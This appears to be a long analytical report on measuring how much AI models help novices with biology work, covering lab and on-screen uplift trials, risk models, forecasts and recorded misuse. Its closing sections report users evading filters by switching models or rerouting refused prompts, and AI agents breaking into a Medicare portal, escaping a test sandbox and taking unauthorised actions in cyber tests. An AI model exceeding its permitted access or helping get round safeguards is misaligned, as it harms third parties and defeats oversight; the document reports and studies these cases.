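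The trial is evidence against very large effects. The upper limits for the pooled estimate and the main result are, by coincidence, both 2.62. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers decide on the smallest uplift that would worry them, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and treat a null result as reassuring only if the data exclude an effect of that size. Its example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. By that standard, the trial is reassuring about average beginners using mid-2025 models. It settles very little for somebody who would worry about a doubling. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on how much uplift is meaningful, and a larger trial would not resolve that.

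Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core tasks with little more than search engines and videos, which gives later trials a baseline for how much novices can do without AI. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, notes that experts had disagreed about this.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the view that beginners mainly lacked tacit knowledge, which a video can partly show but a written answer mostly can't. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that in biology "the real bottleneck is often skill, not knowledge". Other results also fit this view. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were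 helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published evidence for another explanation, that the models often gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and lab notebooks for the cloning task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. A good enough model could work out both from the information provided.

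Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 60 tried something in their last attempt that could have worked. Of the rest, 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces, and four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which made it look as if most had failed at the bench, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them.

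Among the 29 people with a workable approach, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56. Bad advice therefore explains part of the null result but not all of it, because 17 people failed despite having a workable approach.

A rough calculation suggests how much the bad advice may have lowered the AI group's success rate. If all 60 had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32%, against 18% for the internet group. The 32% is probably an overestimate, because people who found the right approach despite poor advice were likely more careful than the rest. The effect on the main result would also have been smaller, since fewer than one in five people in the AI group succeeded at virus production.

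Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely for the cloning task, although participants would still need to recognise the better advice and be able to carry it out.

SecureBio has also disputed the tacit-knowledge explanation. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use the term for everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing a failure that no textbook describes. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. By their estimate, learning to run a procedure in the right order and recognise common problems takes weeks to months, learning to adapt it to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose new kinds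 of failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the easier skills, so a novice's inexperience offers little protection.

Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are easy to pick up, citing the 7,500 students who enter an international cell-engineering competition each year and the more than 130,000 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022. But nearly all of those people presumably had teachers, and a lone beginner would not. SecureBio's own scientists also estimated the learning times from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than measuring them.

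The Active Site results give some support to both sides of the debate over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group taught themselves cell culture in eight weeks, although it was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. This is strong evidence against treating tacit knowledge as a uniform barrier. But about 85% of all participants failed at virus production, even though many had already succeeded at cell culture. Some may have run out of time, since eight weeks is at the short end of what Jia and colleagues think a beginner needs.

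### The same generation of models on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run entirely on computers, which found a much bigger benefit. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice biology questions over two months, with AI on some questions and only the internet on others. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, some with AI and some without. The trial had eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

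Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy somewhat more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, above the 22% average for virologists. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the other three sets that experts had taken. About 90% of those with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

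Both trials used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model age cannot explain why AI helped so much more with tasks on a computer than with work in the laboratory.

A more likely reason is that participants in on-screen tests can submit the model's answer. Even so, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. So people weren't getting the full benefit of the models even when they only had to choose an answer. In a laboratory, they could lose more of that benefit at each further stage, by asking the wrong question, missing an error in the reply, or spilling the sample.

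One task set, a long virus-design exercise, showed no benefit from AI: novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explained the underlying method, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, which would have been in finding the paper. Some participants also received incomplete instructions, and some models refused to answer. If the researchers are right, measured uplift depends heavily on how good the control group's reading material is.

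The size of the benefit may also depend partly on how hard the comparison group tried. Most of the people who did the written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to think nobody cheated, but it equally gave people a reason to give up early on a difficult virology question when their only help was a search engine.

### Smaller trials, and trials with experts

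*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

On the first attempt, three of the five in the AI group finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still happen about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes for the internet group, but the results it gives for the two attempts add up to two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

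The pilot was more useful for showing how AI help can fail. In early sessions the team used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based model they ended up using seemed to avoid this mistake, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any help from the model will show. The danger is that the task may be too hard even with AI, as in the Active Site trial, where almost nobody finished the core tasks with or without it. A good task is one that most people can't finish using the internet but many can finish using a model, and designers may not know what level of difficulty that requires until they have paid for a trial.

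Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, according to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. They had up to 16 hours and did no laboratory work. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would have made it fail.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number of procedures | Average critical failures out of 18 |
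|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody produced a workable procedure, and even the best attempt contained two critical failures. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

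If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, a biologist who averaged 4.3 failures would write a flawless procedure less than 1% of the time, and one who averaged 1.8 would do so about 15% of the time. Models could therefore improve for several versions without visibly changing how many people succeed, and then that number could rise rapidly. The comparison between versions is rough. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using the older Opus 4.5, but each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.6 group had a day less to finish, so the difference may mean nothing.

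In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological agent. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model tended to elaborate on it instead of objecting. A beginner would probably have more trouble spotting this than a biologist would.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The Active Site trial doesn't contradict the first judgement, because it tested models more than a year older.

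### How far a trial resembles a food challenge

A null result in an uplift trial supports only the conclusion that the models tested did not greatly help the participants with the stand-in tasks. That is much narrower than the conclusion from a full food challenge, since a child who passes one can go home and eat the food.

A food challenge uses the actual food, but Active Site's trial only approximated the real task. Active Site had to leave out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the cloning. Participants also did the tasks as separate exercises and never had to join them into one project. These changes made the trial easier than the real task. But participants worked only four hours a day, could not study at home and had no one to ask, whereas someone with a serious purpose might spend a year on it and find a collaborator. METR's co-author writes that nobody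 yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a partial check on stand-in tasks. Researchers would show that performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks before using it to draw conclusions about a dangerous one. The paper suggests that scores on the stand-in should account for at least a quarter of the variation in scores on the other safe tasks. This is a low bar, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5, and researchers would still have to judge whether the result extends to the dangerous task.

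A challenge also tests the patient who is at risk, whereas an uplift trial tests volunteers whom nobody is worried about. Hong and colleagues measured AI's effect on an average beginner. The people who matter most for safety may be unusually determined, or may have some biology training and need help with only a couple of steps. The trial found no sign that biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques. METR's co-author thinks trials with experts will be much harder to run, partly because success is hard to define when the task is to invent something.

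In a double-blind challenge, each patient serves as their own comparison, eating the food on one day and a placebo on another. Zhang and colleagues could do something similar with separate quiz questions. A laboratory trial has to compare different people, because someone who has learned cell culture with AI cannot unlearn it and start again without AI. People vary a great deal in dexterity and patience, so the trial needs many more participants. There is also no placebo for a chatbot, so participants knew which group they were in, although the judges did not.

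AI models also change faster than allergies do. A child may outgrow an allergy over several years, but four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the trial had been over for six months. METR's co-author suggests running large trials about twice a year and relying on cheaper tests in between. The Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took more than a year for a team of four. Most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model for comparison costs little once the participants are in place.

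### Predicting uplift from cheaper tests

Researchers can't run a laboratory trial for every model, so SecureBio proposes finding cheap tests that track how much a model helps people in practice. Vaccine researchers call this kind of measurement a "correlate of protection"; the AI version would be a correlate of uplift. According to the global health organisation PATH, an antibody blood test served as a correlate of protection for COVID-19 vaccines, which let researchers update boosters without repeating long clinical trials.

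*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* sets out how the prediction might work. It defines uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and relates this to a model's scores on several benchmarks:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that shows how much uplift changes when that score rises. Researchers would estimate the weights from past trials, then put in a new model's scores to predict its uplift. They would run another human trial only as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

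Each trial of one model supplies only one value of U, which makes the weights hard to estimate. With one trial, any number of weights would fit. With two trials and one benchmark, researchers could fit a line but would have little data left to test it. At two trials a year, estimating a formula with even three benchmarks would take several years, and by then the earliest models would be long obsolete. Testing several models in the same trial would help.

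Writing questions about the steps where people got stuck, as SecureBio suggests, would probably help more. One candidate from the cloning task is whether a model can identify a workable approach when a confused beginner asks. A developer could check that on a new model without recruiting participants. *Press the Red Button, Dave* supports a similar plan, in which researchers use a few large laboratory trials to develop benchmarks they can run at scale.

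A correlate also has to reflect more than general ability. In mid-2025 the obvious candidate was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 outscored most virologists, but novices with o3 got little measurable benefit in the lab. Even a good correlate may stop working. Once every model gives sound advice about cloning, the score will no longer distinguish between them, and uplift will depend on the next obstacle people face.

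Allergists had a similar problem with peanut IgE, whose 95% cut-off varied widely between studies. Because many clinics had run their own food challenges, allergists could see that the correlate shifted between groups. To learn whether a correlate of uplift also shifts, AI researchers would need laboratory trials with several kinds of user and more than one generation of models.

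## Models and forecasts that turn capability into expected harm

An uplift trial can show how much a model helps people in a laboratory, but a developer deciding how strong its safeguards should be also needs some idea of how much harm that help could lead to. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The simplest way to estimate both together is to multiply:

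expected harm per year = people able to act × share who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

This is the chain from signal to harm with numbers of people added.

### The GovAI model

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) applied this method to one threat, in which one to five people make and release a virus that starts an epidemic and kills more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so it covers only part of the biological risk from AI.

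Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups by education. These are the central estimates without any new help from AI:

| Input | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who could also manage the rest of the attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
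| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

In all three groups, about 20% of attacks would grow into an epidemic, and the average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people.

The number of people is the best-supported input because it starts from American records of degrees and household wealth. For laboratory success, Righetti found only one published estimate and combined it with an expert survey and reference classes (sets of comparable events that have been recorded), including the error rate of surgeons. For the rest of the attack, the reference classes included art-heist-style robberies, plots against American presidents, and 48 recorded cases of individuals who sought biological agents, ten of whom obtained them.

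The share who would try was harder to estimate. A review of past cases found about two people with science degrees in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which Righetti converted to about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. A comparison with attempts to kill American presidents gave about 0.1. Some surveyed experts gave far higher figures, but Righetti suspected they had misread the question.

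The 20% chance of an epidemic is based largely on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive. The death toll estimate draws on natural pandemics.

### A worked example

Of the 150,000 biology PhDs, 20% could make the virus and 67% of those could manage the rest, which leaves about 20,000 capable people. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, that gives 0.006 attacks a year, or one every 166 years. The same calculation gives 0.0016 attacks a year by science graduates and 0.0005 by everyone else, for a total of 0.0081. A fifth of these become epidemics, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% a year. Biology PhDs account for three-quarters of that risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model.

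Now suppose a trial finds that an AI model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and a panel of judges rates the attack plans they write with its help as satisfactory. Righetti makes these changes:

- Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates, doubles for PhDs and rises tenfold for everyone else.
- The share who try doubles in the two groups without PhDs, because people may be more willing to attempt something that has become easier.
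- The share who can manage the rest of the attack stays the same. Righetti assumes that the AI's help with planning only makes up for the lower average ability of the people who now get that far.

The chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.1% a year, and science graduates now account for 60% of it.

Righetti also ran the model 100,000 times with inputs drawn from their ranges. The published estimates are 0.15% a year without such an AI model and 1.0% with one. The 90% ranges overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI model and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the range for the second figure is 1,200 to 305,000. All these figures assume no new safeguards.

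Multiplying the central inputs gives about 28,000 deaths a year, twice the published 14,000. The published figure is the median of the simulations, whereas 2.5 million is an average raised by a few enormous epidemics. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which builds similar models for cyberattacks, warns that rare catastrophes can make up much of the expected harm. A median can therefore be a poor guide to the average yearly toll.

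### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the 0.16% from the worked example changes when one input at a time moves from the bottom to the top of Righetti's 90% range.

| Input changed | Range | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs who would try | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.25% |
| Number of biology PhDs | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07% to 0.36% |
| Biology PhDs who could make the virus | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.34% |
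| Attacks that become epidemics | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.32% |
| Science graduates who could make the virus | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.26% |

The share of biology PhDs who would attempt an attack affects the estimated risk far more than any other input. With that share at the top of its range, the estimated risk without AI help is higher than the central estimate with it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that biological attacks are extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, which is one reason to expect the share to be low.

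An uplift trial with beginners mainly informs the input in the last row, which affects the result least. AI could push that input well beyond the range shown, but even at 11%, with nothing else changed, the chance of an epidemic would be only 0.47%. Nearly half of the increase in the worked example comes from assuming that more people would try, which no laboratory trial can test. Without that assumption, the result would be 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

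The two inputs also multiply each other's effect. Righetti finds that if only science graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of them making an attempt rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

Developers' tests cover only some of these inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that most existing tests measure the early stages of making a weapon, while the later stages with the worst potential consequences have no agreed evaluation.

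Multiplying a long list of factors can also make a risk look too small. Someone who has managed to make a virus is probably unusually capable, and so more likely than average to complete the next step. If a modeller overlooks this and sets three factors at half their true values, the result will be eight times too low. Righetti therefore raised the estimated share of people who could manage the rest of the attack, but kept the model simple by making this adjustment by judgement instead of adding a formal correlation.

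Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) then reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without the AI model to 0.6% with it, fairly close to Righetti's. But they had read Righetti's estimates first, which probably drew their answers closer, and some of their individual ranges did not overlap.

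### Forecasts tied to a trial result

Another approach is to skip the separate factors and ask people directly how a trial result would change the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues did this at the Forecasting Research Institute with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, these 77 people predicted how many novices would complete its core tasks.

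| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast error for the internet group could be due to chance, because a result of 6.6% among 76 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Chance is a poor explanation for the AI group's error, because that group's result is compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%, less than half of what the median respondent expected. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science studies.

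Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. With this fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the chance of an outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of novices succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%.

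In a model that multiplies the factors needed for an attack, if five times as many novices can make a virus and every other factor stays the same, the risk from novices is five times as high. Other obstacles, such as obtaining materials, lower the risk but don't change that ratio. Total risk rises by a smaller proportion only if the newly capable novices are less willing or less able to complete the other steps, or if some of the risk came from other people to begin with.

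The second explanation fits the forecasts well. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and novices' skill has little effect on those accidents or on what states and trained biologists do. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% risk come from these sources and 0.1 from novices. Multiplying the novices' part by five gives a total of 0.7%, which matches the median forecast, and multiplying it by ten gives 1.2%, close to the 1.3% forecast for 50% success. The respondents may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with a risk from novices that grows in proportion to their skill. An increase from 0.3% to 0.7% would also matter in absolute terms, since it means one extra major outbreak every 250 years.

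### How far to trust these forecasts

The missed forecast does not directly discredit the estimated doubling, because forecasters were given the trial result and had to estimate only its effect on the risk. But that effect is harder to predict than the trial result was, and nobody can check the estimate in a reasonable time. A year without an outbreak is 99.7% likely if the annual risk is 0.3% and 99.3% likely if it is 0.7%, so it would hardly favour one estimate over the other.

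The respondents who best predicted the trial had similar views of the wider risk to the group as a whole. The 15 most accurate initially put the chance of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group.

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, but respondents to an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, underestimated how well it would do on a written test. The median forecast of 46 experts was that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

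When Parry and colleagues surveyed their own panel later in 2025, the median risk estimate was again 0.3%, even though the event that was supposed to raise it fivefold had already happened. The two panels differed, and some later respondents may have assumed that safeguards would offset the danger. Still, this is a reason to doubt that people who say a test score would greatly raise the risk will raise their estimates once a model gets that score.

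### Counted patients and guessed attackers

The baseline risk in these estimates is much like pre-test probability in allergy diagnosis. The HealthNuts estimate of 3.0% for peanut allergy is based on roughly 160 allergic infants, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 2.5% to 3.5%.

Righetti's case review found about two people in 30 years who would have chosen a virus. Even if both were clear cases and the records were complete, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the observed one to nearly four times it. The uncertainty is larger than that, because somebody had to judge what each person would have chosen, and the police do not publicise every plot they stop. For the poison ricin, public American records show about one incident every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

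A doctor's estimate for one child can also be partly a guess, but the doctor can check it with a food challenge. Over many patients, these checks show whether about half of the children given a 50% chance of allergy are allergic. People who estimate the risk of an engineered epidemic get almost no such feedback. Even expert opinion is scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its models, and used language models in their place in the others.

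### The case for writing the numbers down

Righetti accepts that the inputs are uncertain but argues that a simple model at least makes the assumptions visible, so others can dispute them one by one. A developer that sees a flagged result and decides against stronger safeguards still relies on a belief about how many people would try to misuse the AI model and how often they would succeed, and that belief is harder to examine without a number. Stelling and colleagues make a related criticism of one developer's safety policy because its capability thresholds serve as rough statements of acceptable risk but give no probabilities.

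This is a good argument for building such models, though not for trusting their central estimates. A figure like 12,000 extra deaths a year is easy to quote without its range, which makes it seem more like a measurement than it is. The models are more useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who both accept a trial's results may still reach very different risk estimates because one thinks 0.03 in a million biologists would try and the other thinks 3 in a million would. Another laboratory trial would not settle that disagreement. Righetti suggests that government agencies may be able to narrow the range for this input because they have records of threats that researchers cannot see.

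## What accidental reactions and recorded misuse show

Records of real events can also show how often a positive result leads to harm. For food allergy, they show that people with a true allergy often react by accident but very rarely die. Muraro, Sublett and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence of anaphylaxis and accidental peanut exposure*, pooled eight studies. For every 100 peanut-allergic children followed for a year, there were about 12 accidental exposures to peanut and 2.7 cases of anaphylaxis. Among children with any food allergy, the rate of anaphylaxis was 3.7 per 100. The review also cites an estimate of 3.25 deaths a year for every million children, which works out at about one death for every 11,000 cases of anaphylaxis.

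The anaphylaxis rates are rough, ranging from 1.2 to 8.9 per 100 across studies, partly because some researchers counted any severe reaction as anaphylaxis. But even the lowest rate would mean thousands of cases of anaphylaxis for each death.

Death rates look higher in hospital figures, which cover a sicker group because many people with anaphylaxis are never admitted. According to *Global trend of food‐induced anaphylaxis*, deaths in the United Kingdom fell from 0.7% of hospital admissions for food anaphylaxis in 1998 to 0.19%, or about one in 500, in 2018. *Risk factors for severe reactions in food allergy* reports that near-fatal reactions are about ten times as common as deaths, and that most people who die had only mild reactions before.

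### What avoidance and adrenaline hide

The low death rate doesn't mean that these children could safely eat peanut, because they rarely eat it. The girl with the harmless positive test eats peanut butter about 100 times a year. A peanut-allergic child who avoids peanut eats it by accident about once in eight years, so avoidance cuts exposure roughly 800-fold. In one Canadian study in the review, 43 of 266 accidental exposures, or about one in six, caused anaphylaxis. The true share is probably lower, because parents are unlikely to notice an exposure that causes no symptoms.

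Avoidance also affects who appears in the records. *A Growing Concern for Cashew and an Unexpected Risk From Almonds* reports, from anaphylaxis registry data, that only 23% of children who had anaphylaxis from tree nuts already knew they were allergic to them. Undiagnosed children were probably still eating nuts, so a simple comparison of diagnoses with reactions could make a nut allergy diagnosis look like a sign of safety.

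It is hard to measure how much a diagnosis helps. *Self‐reported accidental allergic reactions among patients with challenge‐verified food allergy* (Svendsen, Senders and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Danish patients who had reacted in a food challenge. About half replied, and 94% of those had reacted by accident at least once. Among the 220 who had needed urgent medical help, 170 had needed it before the challenge and 121 after it, but the number who had needed it more than once rose from 55 to 74. Many patients had probably lived longer with the diagnosis than without it, which gave them more time to have accidents.

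How much adrenaline helps is also uncertain. Of the Danish patients who had anaphylaxis and answered a question about treatment, only 27% had used an adrenaline injector. Most of the others presumably recovered because most anaphylaxis stops by itself, as Turner (2024) notes in *Using NHS Data to monitor trends*. *Predictors of Fatal Anaphylaxis* (2026) found a link between late or missing adrenaline and death, but 27 of its 28 studies looked back at old records. *Fatal food anaphylaxis in adults and children* reports that injectors were available in few of the Italian child deaths, which would be stronger evidence of benefit if most survivors had used one. Adrenaline very likely prevents some deaths, but these records can't show how many. Doctors advise it because nobody can predict which reactions will become severe.

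### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed record of worrying biological use. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. In all five, the scientists got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries.

| Research | What Claude did | Did the safety filter stop it? |
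|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later edited research documents | Yes, for the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyse data | Yes, on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| How the group of viruses that includes smallpox evades immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No |
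| Cataloguing and redesigning animal venoms | Helped build the catalogue and the design software | Mostly not |
| Redesigning several toxins | Helped with the design and with progress reports | Mostly not |

Anthropic banned the accounts it found in each case, but in the last three its safeguards had mostly let the work through. A headline such as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* could give the impression that they had stopped all of it. Anthropic says the safeguards allowed the venom and toxin work by design. The filter is meant to keep beginners away from known weapons of mass destruction, and this research could equally lead to medicines.

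Blocking the chikungunya request didn't end that project either. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developers set it up so that when Claude refused a prompt, the prompt went to another company's model. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting, which the developers described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. The platform's operator was using Claude again within days of being banned.

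Intent is much harder to judge. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that "it is not possible to determine" whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. To judge that, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions. Scientists who hid their identities might have been working for a secret programme, or they might have been ordinary scientists who wanted the best tools. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the cases before publication, was more alarmed and called them "chilling".

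The cases also give little information about outcomes. Anthropic thought the bird flu project was at a very early stage and Claude's help was mostly clerical. It describes the five cases as evidence of state-linked researchers who keep evading its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude."

The cases also don't test the main concern behind Anthropic's biology flags, which is help for people with only basic training, because the users were working scientists. They don't show how common misuse is either, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable examples. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

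### Cyberattacks with AI

Cyberattacks leave clearer evidence of harm because investigators can often see what the attackers took. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks with little human help. By September 2026 Anthropic had found spies, criminals and lone activists using AI in the same way.

| Attackers | Use of Claude | Recorded result |
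|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it | More than 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African agency |
| Criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters group | Searched for exposed passwords and took data | More than a terabyte stolen from one technology company |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | More than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and student data stolen from an education company |
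| One French-speaking activist | Developed an attack on a flaw in WordPress, which runs many websites | At least four websites broken into, and about 140,000 records taken from a campaign platform |

These are a few striking cases from a larger group. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to build attack tools such as malware.

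It is hard to tell whether capability tests had indicated a risk of these attacks, because Anthropic says only that the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and each name covers several versions with different test results. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger cyber safeguards, so the recorded attacks involved models that it had restricted less.

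That doesn't necessarily mean the tests failed. Most of the break-ins by the suspected ShinyHunters members began with stolen passwords or access keys. A model can be very useful for that kind of crime without being able to find and exploit zero-days by itself, which is what OpenAI's Critical threshold requires. None of the recorded thefts came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They were real but too small to count, like the mild rashes that Melbourne parents saw at home. The Chinese-speaking group's search for zero-days is closer to what the threshold describes, although people built the system that ran it.

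### Break-ins that nobody asked for

In all of those attacks, a person chose to do harm. AI agents have also broken into systems when nobody told them to. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. This happened in June 2026, during a task that *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) describes as health research. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports the prime minister as saying that nobody believed the agent had seen personal information.

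According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment during tests of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published figures for a similar incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine cyber test. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

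Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The figure applies only to that challenge, under unusually permissive conditions. A food challenge can also cause the harm it tests for, but only to a patient who agreed to it or whose parents did.

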